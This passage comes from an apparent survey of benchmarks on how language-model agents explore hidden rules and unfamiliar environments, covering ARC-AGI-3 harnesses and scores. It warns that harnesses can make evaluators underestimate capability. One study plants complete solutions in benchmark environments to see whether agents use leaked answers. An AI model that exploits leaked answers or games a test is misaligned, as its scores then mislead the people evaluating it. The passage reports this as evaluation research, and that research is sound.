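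The experimenters then had the software pick the best of several questions that a model suggested. This almost eliminated worthless questions and raised the average information gain by up to 0.23 bits. But the weaker models still didn't use the better answers well, and their scores rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines hitting ships with avoiding wasted shots. When the software also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, above the 0.72 that GPT-5 reached alone.

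By then, much of the skill came from the harness, which could list possible boards only because people had written the rules of Battleship into it. An agent facing an undocumented program has no such list. Safety evaluators who test only a bare model may underestimate what it can do, since a well-designed harness can make a weak model perform like a strong one. The gains also suggest that a fixed method of calculation could replace some of what looks like reasoning in the better players, at least when the possibilities are known in advance.

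### Tests that can only confirm

Queries are often poor because they test only cases that fit the current guess. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and said that they fitted a hidden rule. People proposed other triples, heard "yes" or "no" each time, and tried to name the rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 will hear "yes" both times without learning that the guess is too narrow. Trying 1-2-3 would reveal the mistake, because it also gets a "yes" but doesn't fit the guess.

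In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave this task to language models, with new rules and up to 45 tests per game. They ran 80 games with each of eleven configurations, which included three Qwen3 models both with and without extended reasoning. The model stated its current guess before every test, so the researchers could compute the ratio of tests that conflicted with the guess to tests that fitted it. A ratio below 1 means the model mostly tried examples it expected to fit the rule.

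All eleven had ratios below 1. The experimenters also tried prompting the model to pick a property of its last example and construct a new example that is the opposite in that respect. The table gives the results for the six configurations that reason before answering.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Rule found | Ratio | Rule found with "opposites" prompt | Ratio with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
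| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 0.19 | 48% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 0.32 | 46% | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 |

Qwen3-32B constructed much better tests only when the instructions called for them. A prompt adds no skill to a model, so some of these failures came from its default behavior. A low exploration score is therefore hard to interpret as a limit on what a model can do.

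The ratio is an imperfect measure. QwQ-32B found the rule more often with the prompt, although its ratio barely changed. Switching on extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Jhaveri and colleagues also acknowledge the well-known objection that a test can fit the guess and still refute it. If the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "numbers that go up by two", then 1-2-3 fits the guess and gets a "no". A test's value depends on whether the possible rules would give different answers, which expected information gain measures. The ratio works reasonably well here because most of the hidden rules are broad.

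Models showed the same habit in a second task, where they place objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. Models with higher ratios again tended to succeed more often. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models to imitate tests made under the "opposites" prompt in the number game. Both then did better with the machine, though not as well as when the prompt told them what to do.

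Transcripts from another test show how a model can keep a false hypothesis. Wu, Zhang and Zhang built BBQ-Bench, which contains 20 hidden functions that take numbers or strings of letters. One function finds the alphabetically lowest letter and moves it one place forward in the alphabet, then moves the second-lowest two places, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings already in alphabetical order, in which the lowest letter is also the leftmost. It concluded that a letter's position in the string determined its shift. When it finally tried an unsorted string, it failed to detect that the result contradicted this conclusion.

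GPT-4.1 did worse on this function when it had more evidence. With only the examples provided at the start, it named the function in 13 of 200 attempts. Once it began collecting its own data, it succeeded in 4 of 182 rounds. Removing the notes it carried from round to round didn't help, so the team concluded that the data itself was misleading the model.

Stronger models did much better on the same set. Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of the tasks, more than the twelve MIT first-year students in the comparison group. It identified 6x³ − 9x² + 2x + 3 in four queries, the minimum needed to determine an arbitrary cubic. But because these functions return whole numbers, a single answer can carry a lot of information. An agent that assumed small whole-number coefficients could have found this cubic with one query, by choosing x = 1,000 and working out the coefficients from the digits of 5,991,002,003.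 The prediction questions also leaked some information, since models sometimes worked out a rule from the inputs they were asked about.

### Does it help to choose the queries?

An agent that chooses each query based on earlier answers should learn more than one that only observes or follows a fixed list of queries. The evidence for this is mixed and depends on how recent the models are.

The oldest of these tests is Oracle, a benchmark of black boxes that Yin and colleagues published in August 2025. It has 96 boxes, 50 easy and 46 hard, in six groups: programs, logic circuits, mechanical systems, ciphers, puzzles and opponents in simple games. Of 32 model configurations, 19 passed a preliminary test on three very easy boxes. With ten turns of exploration, OpenAI's o3 did best in five of the six groups, averaging over 70% on most easy boxes and about 40% on most hard ones.

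Doubling the turns from ten to twenty raised average accuracy by more than ten points on programs, circuits and puzzles, but made almost no difference on ciphers, mechanical systems or games. Outside the games, the longer version also allowed two attempts at each answer instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt rather than from more exploration. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini scored about the same on circuits and ciphers whether the answers to their queries were immediate or delayed, which suggests that they weren't adapting their queries. All three models are now well behind the best.

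*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) compared watching with probing more directly. The hidden structure is a computer program that plays a game, and the agent has to write a program that behaves the same way. There are 75 target programs, 15 for each of five games. In each of five rounds, the agent sees its target play 20 matches against other programs. In the active version, the agent can also write up to five opponents per round to force the target into revealing situations. It can't put the target into arbitrary situations, which makes the test more realistic than one using a box that accepts every input.

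Twelve models closed 34% to 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the target's behaviour, and GPT-5 closed the most. Rahmani and colleagues compared active and passive access for four of them. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, probing reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance from its targets from 0.26 to 0.20, and GPT-5's only from 0.16 to 0.15. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B gained almost nothing on average.

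The probes differed in quality. GPT-5 wrote an opponent for a snake game that avoided walls and collisions, so that games would last longer and show more of the target's decisions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted opponents that stood still. But the results are too noisy to distinguish small differences. When the experimenters repeated Gemma's runs five times, results in three of the five games varied about as much between runs as between targets. GPT-5's gain of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Probes may also have had little to add because passive agents already saw 100 games per target.

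The most recent comparison found larger effects. *ExplorationBench* (2026) tests agents in two invented worlds, a small programming language and a system of logic, whose manuals are wrong in dozens of places. In the language, for example, the computer silently alters every whole number, so an instruction to print 100 prints 127. Agents get four rounds of exploration and then attempt 70 new tasks without access to the world. Before exploring, no run in the programming language scored above 15.7%. Afterwards, the best runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89.0% and 88.1%. Models given extra turns without feedback scored only between 0.5% and 11.0%, so the agents must have learned the rules from their experiments.

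The experimenters also replayed the probes from each model's best run to the same model, which saw the same evidence without choosing it. In the programming language, nine of the ten models did worse. This suggests that current models benefit from pursuing their own hypotheses, unlike the 2025 models in Oracle. But the design favours that conclusion, because the score for free exploration is the best of three runs, while each model had only one attempt with the replayed probes. Luck matters a great deal in this test, as three runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash under identical conditions ended between 6.2% and 79.0%. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to having three tries.

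That spread also matters to a safety evaluator because an average or a single run can hide what a model is able to do in its best runs. Someone who ran Gemini 3.8 Flash once and saw 6.2% would have misjudged its ability.

### When the rule changes

Unlike the hidden rules described so far, which stay fixed, the rule in AdaExploreBench (October 2026) changes partway through an episode without any announcement. Wang and colleagues wrote 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. Each episode presents a series of cases described by several numbers, and the agent chooses one of four responses to each case. A few of the numbers determine the best response. When the rule changes, a different number replaces one of these, and another starts to count in the opposite direction.

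Repeating an old probe is a good way to detect a change in the rule here, though it is pointless when the rule is fixed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest score at 67%, repeated about ten earlier probes per episode after the change. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one and scored 35%. Within individual models, the agent also tended to identify what had changed more often in episodes where it repeated more probes. The link is stronger across models, but it may partly reflect how much each model explored overall, since it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of probes made before the change. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most, about 16, but recognised fewer changes than Gemini.

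After the rule changed, the six models that had been doing better than chance scored an average of 27 points lower in the first group of cases. By the end of the episode, all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. They were better at detecting that a new factor mattered than at detecting that a familiar one had reversed its effect. When the rule stayed fixed throughout, average scores were 6.2 points higher, but GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed, so the rule change can't explain most of its errors.

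In the version that forces agents to probe more, they made an average of 54 distinct probes per episode, up from 34, and scores fell by two points. This suggests that the agents were choosing uninformative cases, although nobody measured how informative the cases were. A calculation like the one for Battleship would have shown whether this was true.

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a related weakness with 474 small query games. In one version, the software gives a false answer to the model's second query and corrects it on the next turn. The model then has to undo whatever it inferred from the false answer and keep the rest. This lowered success much more than adding irrelevant text did. Both studies suggest that models have difficulty withdrawing a conclusion. This matters outside the laboratory because real systems get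 updated and their error messages can be wrong.

### How current the results are

Models have changed quickly enough that the date of a result matters almost as much as its design.

| Test | Newest or strongest models tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet | Over 70% on most easy boxes, about 40% on most hard ones |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% of rules found, 78% with a prompt |
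| Grand and colleagues | GPT-5 | At or above average human play |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 | 92.5% of functions |
| Menaged and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85% at four or five states, at most 25% at eight or nine |
| Fan and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 74% of games |
| Rahmani and colleagues | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro | 72% of the gap closed |
| *ExplorationBench* | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% in the programming language, best of three runs |
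| Wang and colleagues | GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% |

The percentages can't be compared across rows because some designers chose tasks for their difficulty. Fan and colleagues, for instance, discarded games that their preliminary models solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, so a score of 74% partly reflects that choice.

Claims that language models can't adapt their exploration rest mainly on Oracle and are out of date. The low scores on large automata date from June 2026 and may also be outdated. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found most of the 31 altered rules in an invented programming language, which is in many ways harder than identifying a nine-state machine. The longest-lasting finding is that good evidence helps models more than the freedom to collect it. This result appears with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the causal experiments and with GPT-6 Sol in AdaExploreBench.

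The harness and reasoning effort can affect results as much as the choice of model. In RevengeBench, GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort had an average distance of 0.15 from its targets. Moving it to OpenAI's own coding harness reduced the distance to 0.12, and also raising the reasoning effort reduced it to 0.08.

### What the instructions give away

In all these tests, the experimenters do part of the work before the agent starts. Menaged and colleagues tell the agent that a fixed automaton exists, name the two letters it reads and describe both kinds of query. In AdaExploreBench, the agent gets a list of the numbers that might matter, their ranges, and definitions of the four families of rule. In the causal experiments, the experimenters tell it which variables it can change and what each experiment costs. Jhaveri and colleagues require their models to propose a test on every other turn, whether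 or not they would have thought to run one.

These tests can therefore measure how well an agent chooses among permitted queries and uses the answers, but not whether it would suspect a hidden rule that nobody had mentioned, choose to investigate it, or invent a way to do so. An agent in an undocumented program would have to do all of this while working on something else, so a high score could overstate what it would discover in that program. The tests could also underestimate an agent if an artificial puzzle prevented it from using what it knows about real software.

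The unannounced change in AdaExploreBench comes closest to testing whether agents notice such things by themselves. The agents knew that there was a rule, but not whether or when it would change. The experimenters asked them to describe the rule at two points in each episode. In 36% of the episodes that allowed the comparison, agents gave the same description before and after the change. GPT-6 Luna did so in 66% of its episodes, although it could still see the scores its choices earned.

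## Game worlds without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of computer games with no stated rules or goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general reasoning for AI, launched it in March 2026. In most of the controlled tests, the experimenters told the agent what kind of rule to look for. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to find out what the shapes on the screen are, what the buttons do and what counts as winning.

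### What the agent sees

On each turn, the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, or a short series of grids if something on the screen moves. It then chooses a legal action. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, lists seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Each game offers some or all of them. The game does not change while the agent thinks, and the only other feedback is which level the agent has reached.

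*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LS20, a game that new players start without knowing the goal or rules. The player has to carry a symbol to a target, and the symbol has to match the target in shape and colour. Touching a moving marker rotates the symbol. Moving uses up energy, and each refuelling station works only once.

The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only a basic grasp of objects, shapes, physics and goal-directed behaviour. Knowing software conventions should therefore help an agent less in these games than in an office program.

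Every action is also a query, since it reveals something about the game as well as changing it. The agent gets rich feedback about how the game works. One grid could in principle carry 16,384 bits, although the agent can predict most of it from the previous grid. Feedback about the goal is sparse, because the agent learns only whether the level has ended. Since the agent can learn from the grids, a high score doesn't show that it could manage with one-word replies. The same is true of many of Yin and colleagues' black boxes.

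The technical report names four abilities that the games should test:

- exploration, or acting in order to get information
- modelling, or turning observations into predictions
- goal-setting, or working out what to aim for
- planning and execution, or reaching the goal and correcting course on the way

The score combines all four, so an agent that discovers every rule but plans badly can get the same score as one that never finds the rules.

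### How people set the baseline

The foundation paid members of the public to play candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 games. They received no instructions and could attempt each game only once. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

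The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of people is even. An agent therefore has to match a typical successful player to get full marks.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so scores on the public and private games aren't comparable.

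### Scoring by the number of actions

The metric is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the technical report gives the level's score as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

For example, if a human needs 20 actions and the agent needs 40, h/a is 0.5 and the level scores 0.25. An agent that needs 100 actions scores 0.04. The foundation stops its official runs at five times the human count to save money, so an agent that would have finished on its 101st action scores 0.

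The cap keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. According to the report's text, the highest possible level score is 115%, but the printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which allows 132%. Zeng and colleagues apply the cap after squaring, which matches the text. The two versions give different scores only when an agent beats the human baseline.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An agent that completes the first three levels in twice the human number of actions scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 ÷ 15, or 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

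An agent can therefore complete many levels and still get a low score. One that finished every level of every game in twice the human number of actions would score only 25%. But an agent can reason for an hour or run thousands of simulated moves between two actions without losing any points.

### Scores in 2026

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features offered by each model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning between actions and condense long conversations.

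| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The scores through September are for the semi-private games. The November scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal's score for Fable 5.2 is slightly higher than the 79% that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month. Faisal also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the Standard harness and 97.5% with the adapter.

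When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, many news outlets compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

The foundation also runs a competition with much tighter limits. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), entries play hidden games for up to nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access, which rules out the large commercial models. In the December 4 results, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 Grand Prize remained unclaimed.

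*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which tried a few actions at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. Good performance on unfamiliar games is therefore no longer limited to a few companies' best models.

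Some early entries earned points with very little understanding of the games. The winner of a preview contest in the summer of 2025 was a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture and kept trying them. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. That score isn't comparable with later ones because the final set of games was different, but it shows why the foundation penalises wasted actions so heavily.

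### What each harness remembers

The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action. The model's visible reply stays in the record, along with the grids and actions, but once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. (*VISTA* (2026) gives the limit in tokens, the units of text that models read, but OpenAI found that the grids use about one token per character.)

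Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold at most about 42 grids. On the public games, the human baseline averages about 94 actions per level. By the middle of a typical level, an agent may no longer see how the level began, and it will have lost the reasoning behind its earlier moves unless it wrote it down.

In July, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with two changes. The model kept its reasoning, and the harness summarised the record when it grew too long instead of cutting it off. With both changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much output. The published scores don't separate the effects of the two changes. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but neither change gives the model any information about the games.

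The foundation had defended its minimal harness in the technical report because it wanted to measure general ability, not the work people put into preparing a system for one test. Its early experiments showed that such preparation could be misleading. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

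That argument is strong against harnesses built for particular games but weaker against general memory features. In September, ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that one harness measures how models compare under the same conditions, and the other measures how well each model does with its developer's own memory features. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

Its results for Astra show how much memory matters. At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The best adapter run, at high effort, cost $18,817, while the best standard run cost $26,098.

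Astra scored lower on the Standard harness at low effort (17.5%) than with no reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the Standard harness partly measures how well a model takes notes. Astra's notes were very good, with a compact notation for object positions and the order of planned moves.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't win by trying everything. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than AI even after AI could solve the games.

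### Writing the rules as a program

A harness can do much more than preserve memory. Schema, which Zeng and colleagues built, has the model write down the suspected rules of a game as a program. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a program that takes the current situation and an action and predicts what the next screen will look like.
2. The harness replays all the past actions through the program and reports every wrong prediction, so that the model can correct the rules.
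3. The model chooses a target, which can be winning the level or reaching a situation that would test an uncertain rule. The harness searches inside the program for a series of actions that leads there.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

The cycle resembles L*, except that nobody supplies Schema with counterexamples. They have to come from the agent's own actions, so a program can match the whole record and still be wrong about anything the agent hasn't tried.

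On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding harness, and 99.2% in Schema. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.4% and 86.1% in the same two harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 62.3% in OpenAI's coding harness and 96.7% in Schema. None of the configurations scored above 20.2% in the official basic harness.

These are the researchers' own results on the easier games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reported a similar score in July, but for that score the researchers reran any game below 80% with another model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result. The later figures are for each model separately.

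Zeng and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time and running Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check after each action | 52.4% |

The check after each action made the biggest difference. In one run of LS20 without it, the model assumed that refuelling stations were reusable and committed to a plan of 43 actions. The first action showed that a used station disappears, but nothing prompted the agent to check the result, so it carried out the other 42 actions and ran out of energy.

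### Twelve queries on a hidden string rule

Zeng and colleagues also published a complete record of Schema solving a simpler puzzle from a separate set of text games called DiG-bench. The puzzle accepts some strings of the letters a, b, c and d and rejects others. The agent can try any string and gets only "yes" or "no". It then has to classify eight new strings and loses a life for each mistake. The model was GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, and it made twelve queries.

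| Guess at the time | Strings tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | a: yes | The agent guesses that accepted strings end in a |
| Ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba: all no | ba ends in a, so the guess is wrong |
| Starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac: all yes | ac doesn't end in a, so this guess is wrong too |
| More a's than b's | baa: yes; abba: no; cad: yes | All three answers fit |

The important query is ac. The agent's guess at the time implied a "no", and the "yes" made it switch from letter positions to letter counts. Of the eleven queries after the first, six were strings that did not fit the agent's current guess, whereas the models that Jhaveri and colleagues tested mostly tried examples that fitted theirs. This is only one record, which the researchers chose as an illustration, but it shows good probing with one-bit answers.

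The agent classified all eight strings correctly, but the evidence didn't prove its rule. A rule that requires more a's than b's and at least as many a's as c's also fits all twelve answers, and it would have passed the quiz. Trying cca would have distinguished the two rules. As with the unlabelled switches, the agent relied on its expectation that the rule would be simple.

Schema completed all eight levels of this game and lost one life. Astra in the basic harness made three attempts at the same effort, which ended at the third, fourth and fifth levels.

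### The model's skill or the harness's

The scores from early 2026 almost certainly understated what the models could do. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% in the official test but 45.4% in an ordinary coding harness, and the easier public games are unlikely to explain the whole difference. A person who forgot every thought after each move would probably do badly at these games too. How much the March scores understated the models' ability is less clear, because OpenAI ran its experiment on a July model and the Duke harness did not help Opus 4.6 on one of the two games the technical report describes.

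The best score with the Standard harness rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. The harness discarded reasoning both times, so memory doesn't explain the rise either. The models improved a great deal, and they also had more ability than the test showed.

The view that the harness supplies part of the skill fits Schema better than it fits the Provider Adapter. The adapter lets a model keep its own thoughts, whereas Schema detects contradictions that the model might miss and searches for plans that the model would otherwise have to work out itself. Harnesses can also help with perception. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness may show the same game as an image, a grid, a summary of objects or a list of changes, and that the benchmark doesn't specify which. The human testers had no such summaries and couldn't run code.

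But a strong model can apparently do much of this work without Schema. Zeng and colleagues ran Astra three times on each of 21 DiG-bench games. At medium effort, it won an average of 19.3 games with Schema and 8.7 without. Maximum effort closed most of that gap, with averages of 20.3 and 18.0. Tufa Labs found something similar with an earlier competition entry, which won a mid-contest prize. ARC Prize reports that the team attributed its gains to better base models and image input, and found that hand-crafted tools made the results worse.

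The adapter score gives safety evaluators a better estimate of what a model can do, because people who deploy agents will give them memory. The Standard score is more useful for tracking progress over time, because the test conditions stay nearly the same. An evaluator who relied only on the Standard score in September would have judged Astra to be well below the human baseline when it was already above it.

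With scores at 100%, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer measure much improvement in the best systems. As ARC Prize acknowledges, its games are also deterministic, with fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most real environments. And the model is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, so it never has to decide whether there is anything to find out.

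## Simulated tasks in which the agent must decide to look around

In most real work, an agent gets an ordinary task, such as fixing a bug or fetching a key, and must decide whether to look around without being told that there is something to discover. Several research groups have built simulated tasks of this kind. The agents they tested often ignored useful things in front of them, although they could use the same things when someone pointed them out.

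A success score combines an agent's ability to explore with its tendency to explore unasked. Suppose a task requires the agent to check a hidden setting. A diligent agent always checks, but makes sense of what it finds only 40% of the time. An incurious agent checks half the time and succeeds in 80% of those cases. Both score 40%. Adding "look around first" to the instructions would not help the diligent agent but could double the incurious agent's score. A safety evaluator who saw only the original 40% would badly underestimate what the incurious agent can do.

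### Answers left in plain sight

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use complete solutions planted in three existing benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (real bugs in open-source software) and AppWorld (everyday errands in simulated apps). For the first two, the researchers put the solution in a file in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, they added a command whose help text said it returned the complete solution.

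They counted how often the solution appeared in the output the agent read, and how often the agent then opened it, ran it or otherwise referred to it in a command. The table gives both as percentages of all runs.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: seen, used | SWE-Bench: seen, used | AppWorld: seen, used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81%, 37% | 98%, 17% | 98%, 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79%, 50% | 53%, 6% | 100%, 0.3% |
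| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 80%, 50% | 94%, 15% | 91%, 6% |

gpt-oss-120b completed 43.1% of AppWorld tasks when it could get the planted answer to each with one command, compared with 40.5% without the planted answers. On Terminal-Bench, where it used the solutions more often, its score rose from 44.5% to 55.9%.

AppWorld provides the clearest evidence, because the help text explained what the command did. On the other two benchmarks, an agent may have seen only a file name in a list. But even when the SWE-Bench file's name included an instruction to read it first, gpt-oss-120b used the file in 7% of runs, about the same as with a plain name.

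To check whether the agents suspected a trap, the researchers had GLM-4.7 read the agents' reasoning in the turns after each sighting. It found no suspicion in runs where the agent ignored the solution. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of these runs contained no mention of the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it about half the time but usually carried on with its original plan.

The agents were also able to use the solutions. When instructed to find and run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs and completed 82% of the tasks. A much weaker hint also helped. When the file appeared, a message asked the agent whether anything it had observed could be relevant, and use of the file rose from 37% to 53%.

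A model trained not to use leaked answers might also ignore one out of habit, without reasoning about it, in which case a low rate of use would partly reflect good behaviour. The hint is evidence that inattention explains at least some of the gap, because it didn't include permission to use the answer. But this design can't fully separate a lack of curiosity from a reluctance to cheat.

Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the Terminal-Bench solutions from 11% to 37%. On SWE-Bench, adding a dedicated file-editing tool improved task scores in most comparisons but made agents less likely to use the solutions they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the tool start editing right away and skip the inspection they would otherwise do.

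The 37% also overstates what gpt-oss-120b does without being told to investigate, because the study's standard Terminal-Bench prompt included an instruction to investigate every file the agent discovered. With the basic prompt, the figure was 23%. The models tested are well behind today's best, so current agents may behave differently, but an evaluator would still need to know which prompt produced a score.

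Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability "environmental curiosity". *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) defines curiosity more strictly, as keeping a predictive model of one's surroundings, improving it through interaction and using it to choose actions. In the most open-ended form, the agent also decides what to predict. The paper argues that current agents vary their sampling instead of updating such a model. That seems too sweeping, since the models in Schema did revise a program describing a game's rules as they played. But Schema's harness required them to write the program, so those results don't show that they would have done it unasked.

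### Questions after the task

An agent can also finish a task without learning much about its environment. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a method called Task2Quiz. The study used 30 generated text worlds with 3 to 20 rooms, containing locked doors, containers, keys and useless objects. Agents attempted 224 tasks, such as recovering a key from the floor of a canteen, and then answered 1,967 questions about the worlds.

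Some questions were about where things were or how rooms connected. Others were about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, which an agent could learn only by trying to open it. The results below are for agents that could see their full history.

| Model | Tasks completed | All questions correct | Hidden-property questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 50% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64% | 54% | 28% |
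| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 59% | 44% |

Qwen3-32B completed the fewest tasks but got the best quiz score. That score doesn't show that it explored the most, because the correct response was "non-answerable" whenever an agent had never been in a position to learn the answer. An agent that saw very little could earn many points by giving that response. Liu and colleagues found that models often scored this way on questions about directions and connections, because they hadn't visited the relevant rooms.

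This also weakens the study's main conclusion, that a lack of exploration limits agents more than poor memory does. The low scores on hidden properties, which seem to support that conclusion, reflect errors in recall and unjustified guesses as well as missing exploration. The scoring penalises an agent for claiming to know whether a box is locked, not for leaving the box untouched, and the models did badly on these questions both when they had the evidence and when they lacked it. Counting how many properties each agent had uncovered would have tested the conclusion more directly. *Look Before You Leap* uses a measure of this kind, the share of predefined checkpoints that an agent reaches while exploring without a goal.

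The quiz shows that task success is a poor guide to what an agent knows. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easiest worlds and far fewer in the hardest, while its quiz score stayed fairly steady. Adding special memory software usually made results worse. With one such system, Mem0, GLM-4.6's task completion rate fell from 61% to 39% and its quiz score from 52% to 46%. The researchers suggest that the summaries in these systems lose details that the full record keeps.

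### Finding exploration errors in the moves

Evaluators can detect poor exploration from a record of an agent's actions, without questioning the agent afterwards. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) proposed calculating the most that an agent could have earned from what it had discovered. For example, if the best possible reward is 100 and the agent finds an option worth 60 but collects only 50, it has lost 40 points through poor exploration and 10 through poor use of what it found. An agent that found the best option but collected only half its reward would also score 50.

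*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a move-by-move measure of these errors. Agents move around a grid and see only their current cell and the directions open to them, so they have to enter a cell to learn what it contains. Some cells contain subtasks with random names such as "D7UX", which the agent must complete in the right order to reach a final goal. The basic prompt states the goal but recommends no strategy.

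At each step, the measure classifies what a sensible agent could do:

| Situation | Sensible moves |
|---|---|
| No known subtask is ready to complete | Explore |
| The final goal is ready | Go to it |
| Other subtasks are ready, and no reachable cell remains unvisited | Go to a subtask |
| Other subtasks are ready, and unvisited cells remain | Either |

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any sensible destination. With several destinations, however, an agent could wander back and forth forever while always getting closer to one of them. The measure therefore also keeps a "stale score" for the moves since the agent last made progress:

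S = c + e + n

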